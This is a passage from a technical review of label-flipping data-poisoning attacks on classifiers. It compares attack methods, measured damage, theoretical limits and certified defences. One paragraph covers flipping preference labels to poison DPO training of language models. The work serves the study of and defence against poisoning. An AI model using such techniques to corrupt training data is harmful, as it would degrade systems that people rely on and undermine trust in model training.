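Falfa starts from random flips and took about two rounds on average, compared with more than five for alfa. On the slowest dataset, Falfa took 22 seconds and alfa took 406. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Falfa attacked a neural network on a machine with a fast graphics processor, while alfa attacked an RBF SVM. Chang and colleagues use a linear-programming solver to choose the labels, but sorting by m − m′ would give the same result when all flips count equally toward the attacker's limit.

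Both attacks search for labels that a classifier can fit, so the poisoned training set may look easy to classify. In Chang and colleagues' tests, random flips reduced training and test accuracy at a similar rate, whereas the chosen flips could reduce test accuracy without a similar drop in training accuracy to warn of the problem.

### Following a gradient through the labels

Labels are either −1 or +1, so the attacker's objective has no gradient with respect to them. Alfa-cr, the continuous-relaxation attack by Xiao and colleagues, therefore allows values in between. It calculates how the objective would change if, for example, a label moved from 1 to 0.9, then adjusts all the labels in the direction that increases the victim's loss. At regular intervals it converts the result into real flips, starting with the labels that have moved furthest.

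To calculate the slope, the attacker has to predict how the SVM would respond to a tiny label change. Xiao and colleagues assume that such a change does not move any example between categories, such as from reserve point to support vector. The changes in the multipliers and bias then follow from a set of linear equations. Larger label changes do move examples between categories, so the attacker retrains the SVM after each step.

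This method can miss harmful flips of reserve points. A reserve point has a multiplier of zero, and a tiny change in its label leaves the multiplier at zero, so the SVM does not change. The slope for that label is therefore zero, even if fully flipping it would do great harm. In the earlier one-feature example, the spam emails at 7 were the best targets, but alfa-cr would calculate no benefit from changing their labels. It can target a reserve point only after other changes have turned that point into a support vector.

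The attack in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) also follows a gradient, but towards weights w* that the attacker chooses in advance. It maximises the cosine between w* and the victim's weights. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy can obtain w* by training on the data with every label reversed, which gives w* = −w. Maximising the cosine with −w is the same as minimising the cosine with w, so in this case the objective is alfa-tilt's with the correct sign, except that Zhao and colleagues include the bias among the weights.

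Their approximation is cruder than alfa-cr's within each step. It holds every multiplier fixed and treats the effect of label i on weight j as α_i x_ij, although the attacker retrains between steps. For the accuracy-lowering attack on a linear model, working through the derivative shows that the slope for flipping example i is proportional to

α_i y_i (w_⊥·x_i),

where w_⊥ is the part of the clean weight vector at right angles to the current poisoned weights. This resembles the full weight-ranked score, y_i (w·x_i), but leaves out the part of w that would only stretch or shrink the current weights.

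Before any flips, the current weights equal the clean weights, so w_⊥ is zero and the gradient gives no direction. Zhao and colleagues therefore start the search from random values and report the best result of 50 runs. The factor α_i also gives SVM reserve points a slope of zero, just as in alfa-cr. Logistic regression doesn't have this problem because every example's coefficient is positive.

### Computing the flips on a surrogate model

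An attacker who does not know which learning algorithm the victim uses can compute the flips against a surrogate model instead. Zhao and colleagues tested five kinds of surrogate against eight kinds of victim, with a flip budget of 30%. These are some of the victims' accuracies on Spambase, a standard set of emails:

| Surrogate used to choose the flips | Linear SVM victim | Logistic regression victim | RBF SVM victim | Nearest-neighbour victim |
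|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 45% | 47% | 55% | 70% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 48% | 67% | 70% |
| RBF SVM | 83% | 81% | 54% | 71% |

Flips chosen for one linear model worked well against the other linear model and also did considerable damage to the RBF SVM, but flips chosen for the RBF SVM barely transferred to the linear models. The difference was even greater on the Skin dataset, where the RBF attack reduced an RBF SVM's accuracy to 38% but left a linear SVM at 94%. A likely reason is that flips can bend a curved boundary in one region without combining to rotate a flat one.

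The nearest-neighbour figures don't show how well the attack would transfer to new emails, because Zhao and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy on the training examples, judged by their correct labels. With the default settings of the software they used, a nearest-neighbour model copies the label of the single closest training example, which in this test is the example itself. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the model scores about 70% whichever labels the attacker chose.

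The results for linear models are more encouraging for weight-ranked flipping, because they suggest that an attacker can use the weights of a logistic regression to attack an SVM. But the surrogates were trained on the victim's own training data, so only the learning algorithm was unknown to the attacker. An attacker who had to train the surrogate on different messages might estimate the weights less accurately, and this experiment doesn't measure how much less.

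In *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers* (2021), Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues use a surrogate model to narrow the search. Their attacker knows the training data and its features but not the victim's algorithm. The attacker fits an ensemble of decision trees as the surrogate and calculates the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction for each example. A small slope means the surrogate fits the example well. The attacker keeps the examples with the smallest slopes, adds a random sample of the others and searches for flips only within that pool.

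The simplest version tries random sets of flips from the pool, retrains the classifier on each and keeps the most damaging set. Its first stage is close to ranking examples by confidence, because logistic loss has its smallest slopes at confident, correct predictions. The method could therefore improve on plain confidence ranking by finding a better combination of confident examples, but it will miss combinations that depend on many examples near the boundary.

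### The best flips for a single training step

Choosing which labels to flip is much easier if the attacker cares only about the next training step. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that in this case a simple ranking is optimal for logistic regression under a particular measure of harm.

Write each label as t_i, equal to 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and let p_i be the filter's current probability that message i is spam. A training step on a batch of N messages moves the weights in the direction

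(1/N) Σ (t_i − p_i) x_i.

Let Δ be this direction when all the labels are correct. The attacker wants the poisoned step to oppose Δ as strongly as possible, so they minimise the inner product of the two directions. The probabilities p_i depend on the current weights and not on the labels in this batch, so they stay fixed while the attacker decides. Flipping message i therefore lowers the inner product by

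y_i (Δ·x_i) / N,

where y_i is its correct label in the usual −1 or +1 form. No other flip affects this amount. The best set contains the examples with the largest positive values of y_i (Δ·x_i), up to the budget, and the attacker leaves the rest alone.

The current version of the paper extends the proof to any number of classes. For each example under their control, the attacker finds the class that would oppose Δ most and calculates the improvement over the correct label. They then flip the labels with the largest improvements and skip any example that offers none. This rule also removes the mismatch between the text and the pseudocode of the two-class attack.

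Mohgaonkar and colleagues' result for an SVM with a small C holds for a similar reason. The multipliers are fixed in that case, as the predicted probabilities are here, so each flip has a separate effect and the attacker can find the best set by ranking the flips. The attacker compares flips without retraining the model, so the problem no longer has two levels.

The theorem does not cover the attacker's goal of high error at the end of training, which depends on all future steps. Opposing the honest step may only keep the weights small for longer, and small weights can still classify messages correctly.

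### Comparing the reference direction with the weights

Δ matches the mean-difference direction when training starts from zero weights, and it also lines up with the trained weights at the end of clean training if the victim uses a squared penalty. At the minimum of the logistic loss plus λ‖w‖², the slope with respect to w must be zero, so

Σ (t_i − p_i) x_i = 2λw.

The left-hand side is N times Δ when the batch contains the whole training set. If the bias has no penalty, its part of Δ is zero. An attacker who reads a fully trained logistic regression and ranks examples by y_i (Δ·x_i) therefore gets the same order as weight ranking that uses every feature. If the weights have no penalty either, Δ is zero at the minimum and gives no ranking.

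Between these two points, Δ reflects what the model has yet to learn. A word can have a large weight but contribute little to Δ because the model already relies on it about as much as the correct labels justify. But once flipped labels have lowered the weight of "prize", the correct labels would raise it again, so Δ has a large component on "prize". The attacker then flips more messages that contain the word to block the recovery, which an attacker who ranks by the original weights cannot do in response.

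Several of these attacks turn out to score examples by an inner product, y_i (d·x_i), and differ mainly in the direction d. Leaving the bias aside, and writing w for the clean weights and w′ for the current poisoned ones, the directions for a linear model are:

| Attack | Direction d |
|---|---|
| Weight ranking with every feature | w |
| Falfa | w − w′ |
| Zhao and colleagues, lowering accuracy | the part of w at right angles to w′, with each score multiplied by α_i |
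| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Δ, the step that correct labels would cause from the current weights |

Of the four attacks, only weight ranking keeps its direction fixed throughout. The other three update theirs as they proceed, which partly accounts for the effect of retraining but requires either access to the current weights or repeated training of a copy.

### Choosing afresh at every step

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker reads the model throughout training, so the attacker can keep revising the flips, over 200 passes in the experiments. A flip that harms the model early on may become useless later, and the attacker can then restore that message's correct label and flip another.

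An attacker who can flip labels in each training round is in a much stronger position than one who flips them once in a stored dataset, which makes their flip budgets hard to compare. With a budget of 5% of the labels per round, the attacker can flip far more than 5% of the examples over the course of training, whereas 5% of a stored dataset always refers to the same examples. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker is limited to the examples on their own worker, though. A larger share of the batch gives them more high-scoring candidates, and in the experiments this helped more than being allowed to flip a larger fraction of a small share.

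El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without continuous access train a local surrogate on the accessible examples and apply the same rule to it. The attacker could then estimate Δ without reading the victim model, although errors in the surrogate might accumulate as the two models diverge.

An attacker can also use gradients to choose one fixed set of flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) does this for direct preference optimisation, which trains language models on pairs of answers labelled by which is better. Reversing a preference adds a known vector to the training gradient, much as flipping a label does in logistic regression. The attacker picks a target for the total change and selects the flip that best matches the target's direction. They then subtract that flip's effect from the target and look for the best match to what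 remains.

The subtraction lets the attacker account for flips that duplicate each other, which a single ranking doesn't do. In the paper's test, the attacker flipped 48,000 preferences and came within about 9% of the target change. The printed selection rule ignores the sign of the match, so it could choose a flip that pushes the gradient the wrong way; requiring a positive match would prevent this. Unlike El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker, this one sets all the labels before the victim starts training, so it cannot respond to how the model changes.

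## Measured damage from random, ranked and optimised flips

Farfirst is the best-measured stand-in for weight-ranked flipping. It flips the examples furthest from the boundary, and weight ranking does much the same when it uses every feature, so published comparisons of farfirst with random and optimised flips give a rough idea of how weight ranking would perform.

### Farfirst on small SVMs

Xiao and colleagues began with two artificial datasets of two features each, one with classes separated by a straight line and the other by a parabola. They flipped 20 of the 200 training labels, trained linear and RBF SVMs with C = 1, and measured the error on 800 clean examples. The most striking result was for the RBF SVM on the parabolic data, where the strongest attack, correlated clusters, raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%, an additional 154 mistakes.

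The optimised attacks generally did more damage than farfirst, nearest or random flipping. The random baseline was stronger than usual because Xiao and colleagues drew ten random sets of flips and kept the most damaging one. If their results follow a bell curve, the most damaging of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. An attacker who flips labels at random and cannot test the result would do less harm than this baseline suggests.

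They then took 500 training examples from each of five real datasets and tested on another 500. For each dataset and kernel, they chose C by cross-validation:

| Dataset | Features | C, linear SVM | C, RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| dna | 124 | 0.0078 | 1 |
| acoustic | 51 | 0.016 | 8 |
| ijcnn1 | 23 | 4 | 64 |
| seismic | 51 | 4 | 8 |
| splice | 60 | 0.062 | 4 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the four optimised attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while farfirst, nearest and random flipping hardly reached 30%. Correlated clusters was the strongest attack overall, but alfa and alfa-tilt did about as well on acoustic and ijcnn1 with much less computation.

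The 30% figure summarises results for both kernels, so it probably understates how well farfirst works against linear models. Xiao and colleagues note that farfirst did rather well against linear SVMs, as it had in the 2012 paper on alfa, but poorly against RBF SVMs. On a linear SVM, ranking by confidence therefore seems to do more damage than random flipping and less than optimised flipping, though on some datasets it comes close to the latter.

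The five datasets provide little evidence about how C affects the damage. The linear SVMs' values of C differ by a factor of about 500, but each dataset has only one value per kernel, so a difference between two datasets could come from C or from the data. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* repeats the comparison on RBF SVMs with C = 1,024 for acoustic, seismic and splice, at least 128 times the values above. Error rates from one paper therefore don't replicate those from the other, even though the datasets have the same names.

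Farfirst stands in only for ranking by every feature. None of these experiments includes an attacker who ranks by a few high-weight features.

### An attack guided by important features

The closest thing to a test of feature ranking comes from malware detection. In *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration*, Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used data on Android apps, where each feature counts how often an app makes a particular sequence of three system calls. Their attacker fits decision trees to the data to find the most important features, then takes malware samples with values above zero on those features and relabels them as benign.

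This attack uses the same idea as weight-ranked flipping, with a decision tree's feature importance in place of a linear classifier's weights. But importance has no sign, so the chosen features may include some that indicate benign apps. Relabelling malware that has those features would strengthen a valid signal. The attack also only filters samples by these features and doesn't rank those that pass. If the important sequences are common, most malware will pass, and the attack will be close to flipping malware at random.

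Ramirez and colleagues compare this attack with random flips from both classes and present the results in charts rather than a table. They report that the attack increases false negatives far more than false positives, using a decision tree as the example. Any attack that relabels only malware would tend to do that. To show that the features matter, they would also need to compare the attack with relabelling the same number of malware samples at random.

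Their random attack does have a table of results:

| Victim | Accuracy, no poisoning | "25%" | "50%" | "75%" | "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97.4% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 89.7% | 86.7% |
| Random forest | 99.5% | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 98.8% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 66.3% | 56.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6% | 92.0% | 80.5% | 70.2% | 61.3% |

These percentages cannot be the share of training labels that are wrong, because a logistic regression trained on fully reversed labels would be right about 3% of the time, not 87%. Ramirez and colleagues describe injecting the flipped samples into the training set, so the correct labels may have remained alongside them. The table may also contain a copying mistake, since the random forest's results at 50% exactly match the decision tree's at 25% on all five metrics.

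### Random flips across different models

More recent experiments measure random flipping, so they are evidence about the baseline. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three models on 8,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They picked training images uniformly at random and gave each one a random wrong label out of the nine available. Accuracy on 2,000 clean test images fell by the following number of percentage points:

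| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

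The linear models clearly lost more accuracy than the random forest, which averages the votes of 100 decision trees. Finer comparisons are unreliable because Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, and with 2,000 test images the standard error of each accuracy is between 0.5 and 1 percentage point. The linear SVM's apparent recovery on Fashion-MNIST between 10% and 20% could easily be due to chance, and so could all of the random forest's losses.

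The random forest has no such advantage in the table from Ramirez and colleagues, where logistic regression held up best and the random forest lost 35 points. The two studies use different data and define the poisoning rate differently, so neither ranking of models should be taken as general.

Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, tested eight models on a much larger dataset of 216,352 Windows files with 54 features. They flipped 10% and then 20% of the training labels at random in each class. Some of their test accuracies are:

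| Model | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Linear SVM | 92.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Random forest | 83.7% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Small neural network | 71.9% | 83.3% | 76.9% |

These losses are surprisingly large. With about 3,400 training examples per feature, random flips should mostly cancel in a linear model, apart from any bias that the loss function introduces. The training accuracies suggest that they did. After 10% of the labels were flipped, logistic regression agreed with 84.5% of the labels in its training set. If its errors are unrelated to the flips, it was right on 93.1% of the true labels, compared with 93.2% before the attack, so the classifier seems to have barely changed.

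The logistic regression's nine-point drop in test accuracy is therefore hard to explain. Some test labels may have been flipped too. The unattacked model would score 83.9% on a test set with 10% of its labels reversed, close to the reported 83.3%. This is only a suspicion, because Aryal and colleagues state that they left the test data alone and the match is looser at 20%. But the SVM shows a larger discrepancy. Its training accuracy also implies that it was right on about 93% of the true labels, yet its reported test accuracy is 67%.

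The unattacked decision tree's test accuracy is another reason for caution. It was 59.7%, while calling every file malware would score about 65% if the test set has the same mix of files as the whole dataset. Aryal and colleagues attribute the SVM's recovery at 20% to their flips being unguided. It's better not to use these results to estimate how much harm random flips do, because they are erratic and each condition had only one training run.

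At the other extreme, *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that an SVM's accuracy was almost unchanged until more than 60% of the labels were flipped, and fell only slightly at 70%. Random flips between two classes could not produce this result, because most labels are wrong once more than 50% are flipped. With ten classes and flips spread evenly among them, the correct label is still the most common at 60%, since 40% of examples keep it and each wrong class gets less than 7%.

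*Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (2021) compares random label flips with flips chosen by distance from an SVM's boundary. Accuracy fell from 99.9% to 44.1% with 50% random flips, but flipping at that rate removes all the information in two-class labels, so any classifier should be reduced to guessing. The useful comparison is at lower flip rates, where the results were uneven. Accuracy sometimes rose as the flip rate increased, for example between 20% and 25%.

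### Flips chosen again on every pass

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report the most severe damage in recent work. Their attacker chooses new labels to flip on each of 200 passes through the data. They trained logistic regression to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST and airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over six runs. Flipping 0.1% of the labels on each pass reduced accuracy by about 6%, and with a budget of 25% the attacker could keep accuracy at the level of random guessing. With ten classes, a budget of 5% reduced accuracy by 10–19%.

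On the digits, 0.1% is only about ten labels per pass. The exact number is unclear because the paper lists 6,903 training images and 7,877 test images, which are actually the total numbers of 0s and 1s in MNIST.

Part of the damage may come from the scale of the features. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi kept MNIST's original pixel intensities, which run from 0 to 255. With their learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64, one flipped label on an average digit changes that digit's score by about 90 in a single step. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the change would be about 0.001. On the larger scale, a few flips could lower the classifier's measured accuracy if they come shortly before the measurement, whichever examples the attacker picked.

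The experiments have no random-flip baseline, so they don't show how much the choice of labels contributed to the damage. Some results suggest that the choice mattered little when the attacker controlled a small share of the data, because accuracy was then the same whatever fraction of those labels the attacker could flip. An attacker who can flip all of them has almost no choice to make, except to skip any label that already suits the attack.

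One of their two attacks is nonetheless a close relative of weight ranking. It steers the model towards a target that they obtained by training on fully reversed labels. For logistic regression, that target is −w, where w is the clean weight vector. If the current weights are w′, the attack scores each example by

y_i (w + w′)·x_i,

with the bias counted as one of the weights. When training starts from zero, this is the full weight-ranked score. It remains so for as long as w′ points in the same direction as w.

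El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared this attack with one that opposes the honest gradient. The two did about equally well when the attacker controlled less than about 20% of the data. Above that, opposing the gradient worked better, by around 0.2 in accuracy. They consider this difference too small to matter much in practice, but if accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, it is around 20 percentage points.

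This is the most direct evidence that ranking by the weights can match a more sophisticated way of choosing flips. It is still fairly weak, because the choice of labels may hardly have mattered when only a small share was flipped, which would explain why the two attacks matched there. The attacker also updates the ranking throughout training, unlike someone who tampers with a stored dataset.

### Why the numbers do not share a scale

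El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's 0.1% is a fresh budget on each of 200 passes, while Xiao and colleagues' 20% is a single fixed set of flips. The results therefore don't show that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack is hundreds of times more efficient than alfa.

The effect of a given rate of random flips also depends on the number of classes. In a two-class problem, 20% random flips leave a 60-point gap between the right label and the wrong one. In Khan and Abusaqer's ten-class experiments, the same rate leaves the right label with 80% and each wrong one with about 2%, a gap of almost 78 points.

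Random flips also do more harm when there are few training examples per feature. Xiao and colleagues had between 4 and 22, Khan and Abusaqer had about 10, and Aryal and colleagues had thousands. A ratio of optimised to random damage measured on 500 examples may therefore underestimate the ratio for a large spam filter.

Some papers report the damage as a multiple of the original error. According to Ramirez and colleagues, the greedy attack in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* multiplied the error by 6.0 on MNIST, 4.5 on Spambase and 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset. Such multiples make attacks on accurate classifiers look stronger. An error that rises sixfold from 1% to 6% grows by fewer percentage points than one that doubles from 10% to 20%.

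### The missing comparison

Only comparisons within a single experiment are reliable, and the one by Xiao and colleagues remains the most useful for judging how weight ranking compares with other attacks. It supports the claim that confidence ranking does more damage than random flips on linear SVMs and usually less than the best optimised attack. It does not show whether an attacker should rank by a few features or by all of them.

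*Data poisoning attacks against machine learning algorithms* covers more models and more realistic data. It compares random and distance-based flips on six algorithms, including SVMs and logistic regression, using spam, botnet, malware and cancer datasets. Distance-based flipping again ranks examples, so even a clear win over random flips would not settle the question about features.

The missing experiment would compare feature-ranked flips with margin-ranked flips, random flips and an optimised attack such as alfa, all with the same budget, dataset and linear classifier. Because a feature-ranked attack may flip mostly one class, the experiment would also need random flips that take as many examples from each class as that attack does. Otherwise, the effect of a shift in the bias could be mistaken for a benefit of ranking by weight. Repeating the comparison with several values of the SVM's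 C parameter and several random samples of the data would show whether any advantage depends on that setting or on chance.

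## How many flips an attack needs

To know how safe a training set is, a defender needs the smallest number of flips that could do a given amount of damage. Testing one attack shows how many flips that attack needed, but another might do the same damage with fewer. The minimum depends on whether the attacker wants to raise the overall error or change the prediction for one chosen email.

### Limits on the overall error

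Kearns and Li proved an early limit in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, each training example has a probability η of coming from an adversary, who can supply any message with any label. No learning algorithm can then guarantee an error of η/(1 − η) or less, however much data and computing time it has.

In a simplified version of their argument, two possible rules for spam disagree about only one kind of message, which makes up a share p of all mail. The adversary corrupts a share η of the training examples, making each one a message of that kind with the wrong label. Correctly labeled messages of that kind then make up a share (1 − η)p of the training set, and mislabeled ones make up a share η. If p = η/(1 − η), the two shares are equal, and the training data look the same whichever rule is true. The learner has to guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies a share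 p of the mail.

In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) study a stronger adversary, who sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to replace. The limit then rises to 2η. If the disputed messages make up 2η of the mail, this adversary can create a tie by mislabelling half of them, which requires corrupting only a share η of the mail. With 10% corruption, the limit rises from 11% to 20%.

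Both adversaries can write whole messages, which a label flipper cannot do. The first argument depends on this power because its adversary adds extra copies of the disputed message, but the second requires only wrong labels. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) considers an adversary who picks the examples but can change only their labels, and gives 2η as the best guarantee for any learner that makes a fixed prediction for each message. Blanc also constructs a learner that gets close to η by making some predictions at random. In the tie above, such a learner could toss a coin for each disputed message and get half of them right.

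More data does not remove these limits, although it usually does when the flips are purely random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy under random flips at any rate below one half.

Given enough data, a learner can also get an error rate close to 2η by choosing the rule that contradicts the fewest training labels. If the true rule is among the options, it contradicts only the flipped labels, a fraction η of the total, and the chosen rule contradicts no more than that. Wherever the two rules differ, one of them must contradict the label, so they differ on at most 2η of the training examples.

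In the set of 100 emails with word A, the best rule based on A alone gets 25 wrong. Here the same reasoning limits the increase in errors to twice the number of flips. Thirteen flips of spam containing A raised the errors of the SVM with C = 10 from 25 to 50, an increase of 25 against a limit of 26. This SVM happens to learn the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. After the 13 flips, sending everything to the inbox contradicts 37 labels, while the original rule contradicts 38. Against a learner of this kind, 12 flips could add at most 24 errors, so weight-ranked flipping added 25 with the fewest flips possible.

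Other learners can lose more than 2η. The same 13 flips lowered the mean-difference rule's accuracy by 50 points. An SVM can also exceed the limit. In the earlier example with one numerical feature, flipping three of 25 labels (12%) made the filter misclassify ten emails (40%). The original boundary contradicted only the three flipped labels, but the hinge loss penalised those three so heavily that training produced a boundary that made ten mistakes. So no learner with fixed predictions can guarantee a worst-case loss of accuracy below 2η, and an ordinary SVM does not guarantee even that.

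### The fewest flips against one email

Gupta and colleagues study an attacker who wants one test example to get a particular label and knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. They define the robustness of the training set, r, as the fewest training labels that must be changed for some linear classifier to fit the whole training set and give the test example the attacker's label. Equivalently, r is the fewest errors a linear classifier can make on the original training set while giving the test example that label.

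By this definition, r does not depend on how the victim trains, so it can be much higher or lower than the number of flips needed against a real filter. For example, if the attacker wants an email containing word A to reach the inbox, r is 50, because any classifier that uses only A and sends this email to the inbox contradicts at least 50 of the 100 original labels. Yet 13 flips were enough against the SVM. The definition requires a perfect fit, so r also counts emails that the filter already got wrong before the attack.

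The opposite problem arises when the data are easy to separate. Many linear classifiers may fit the altered labels, but only some give the test example the label the attacker wants, and the victim's training method may produce one of the others.

The handwritten "0" could be classified as a "4" if two of the 1,404 training images of 0s and 4s were relabeled. Both of those images were 0s. Gupta and colleagues also found test digits for which relabeling one image was enough. These results show that a suitable classifier exists, not that training would produce it.

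### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in polynomial time, and one that did would also solve every other problem in the class NP in polynomial time.

The proof starts from vertex cover, a known NP-complete problem. Given a network of points joined by lines, the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has a chosen point at one end or both. In terms of email, the translation is:

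- Each point becomes a legitimate message that contains one word of its own.
- Each line becomes a spam message that contains the words of its two end points and the extra word "offer".
- The test message contains only "offer", and the attacker wants it in the inbox.

Suppose first that the classifier has no bias. To send the test message to the inbox, it must give "offer" a negative weight. A line's message can then score as spam only if at least one of its other two words has a positive weight. That word's one-word message then also scores as spam, so the attacker must have flipped its label. The words whose messages were flipped therefore cover every line whose message keeps its label. Flipping a line's message never helps, because flipping the message of one of its end points does at least as much. The attacker therefore needs as many flips as there are points in a smallest vertex cover.

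The published proof allows a bias but does not account for its effect. With a weight of 1 on every word and a bias of −2, the one-word messages score −1 and the three-word messages score 1. This classifier fits all the original labels and already sends the test message to the inbox, so the attacker needs no flips. The conclusion still holds, because adding enough blank messages labelled as spam repairs the proof. These messages prevent a negative bias unless the attacker flips them all, which would take more flips than covering every line.

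### Bounding the number from both sides

For small training sets, a solver can find r exactly. Gupta and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers:

minimise over w, b and δ: Σ δ_i,

subject to: y_t f(x_t) ≥ ε,

y_i f(x_i) + M δ_i ≥ ε for every training example i,

y_i f(x_i) − M(1 − δ_i) ≤ −ε for every training example i,

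with each δ_i equal to 0 or 1.

Here x_t is the test example, y_t is the label the attacker wants for it, M is a large number and ε is a tiny positive one. The second constraint makes the classifier's prediction match label i when δ_i is 0, and the third makes it differ when δ_i is 1. The attacker has to flip each label where δ_i is 1, so the sum is the number of flips.

For larger sets, Gupta and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve the program for each part and add the results. The best classifier for the whole set makes r errors, and it makes at least as many errors on each part as the best classifier for that part, so the sum cannot exceed r.

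For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test example with the attacker's label, train a classifier on the enlarged set and count its errors on the original labels. Any classifier that gives the test example the attacker's label provides an upper bound, so they train ten and keep the lowest count.

They calculated both bounds for every test example in 15 datasets. They also flipped the labels found by the upper-bound method, retrained and checked whether the prediction became the one the attacker wanted. These are seven of the datasets, with averages over the test examples:

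| Dataset | Training examples | Upper bound on r | As a share of the training set | Lower bound on r | Attacker's label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 11 | 0.8% | 0.03 | 17% |
| Letters | 1,335 | 38 | 2.9% | 0.7 | 55% |
| Essays (language-model features) | 11,678 | 351 | 3.0% | 0 | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 87 | 33% |
| Clothing pictures | 10,800 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 0.01 | 98% |
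| Tweets (word features) | 18,000 | 4,256 | 23.6% | 7.7 | 100% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 111 | 93% |

Gupta and colleagues mention average robustness as low as 3% in their introduction, but the average for handwritten digits is below 1%. All these percentages are upper bounds, so the true values of r may be lower.

The lowest bounds make the attacks look easier than they are. On the digits, flipping the 11 or so labels produced the prediction the attacker wanted only 17% of the time. The high bounds on other datasets probably include many examples that no linear classifier fits. Gupta and colleagues tested IP-Relabel, an earlier method that uses the victim's own model. On the tweets, it flipped an average of 216 labels instead of 4,256 and still got the desired prediction about half the time.

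The lower bounds are usually too weak to reassure a defender. The average bound was below 1 on 11 of the 15 datasets, probably because the data is split into parts. When a part has fewer examples than features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels. On the census data, however, the bound was above 500 for 5% of test examples, although it was zero for most. Calculating the bound took an average of less than four minutes per test example on an eight-core machine.

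### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A certificate guarantees that no set of label flips up to a given size can change a model's prediction. It applies to a known training method, so it avoids the main weakness of r.

An influential early version appeared in 2020, in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Imagine making many copies of the training set, flipping each label in each copy with probability q, and training a classifier on every copy. The classifiers then vote on a test email. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, an attacker who flips r labels beforehand cannot change the winner as long as

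r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

The guarantee works because the random flips make it hard to distinguish two training sets that differ in only a few labels, so the vote cannot change much between them.

The vote has to be extremely lopsided. At q = 10%, a 99% majority does not certify even one flip. Certifying three flips takes a majority of about 999,993 in a million, and certifying 19 requires that no more than about two classifiers in 10³⁰ dissent. Nobody could confirm such a majority by training classifiers and counting votes. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use least squares, which scores a test email with a weighted sum of the training labels, where the weights depend only on the features. A formula then gives an upper bound on the share of dissenting votes without any sampling, in about the time an ordinary prediction takes.

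The smoothing defence was tested on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. Without the defence, an attacker could change more than 99% of the test predictions with at most 23 label flips per prediction. With it, 81.3% of the predictions were correct and certified against 23 flips. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, half of the test predictions were correct and certified against 175 flips.

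These guarantees cover only the smoothed classifier, not an ordinary SVM. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy on clean data. Rosenfeld and colleagues report 94.5% accuracy with smoothing at telling handwritten 1s from 7s, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. The formula is also conservative, and a calculation that takes more compute certified about twice as many flips from the same vote.

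### Exact certificates

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, determine exactly whether a given flip budget is enough to change an SVM's prediction. They replace the retraining step with the equations that the trained SVM must satisfy, which turns the attacker's two-level problem into a single mixed-integer program.

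The program has three yes-or-no variables for each training example. One sets the example's label, and the other two record whether it becomes a reserve point, a margin support vector or an error vector after retraining. The solver looks for the labels that push the test example's score as far as possible towards the other class. If even those labels don't change the sign of the score, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

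The method covers SVMs without a bias term, using any kernel, including a linear one. It is also exact for infinitely wide neural networks that train like an SVM. For a network of finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability and only if the network is wide enough.

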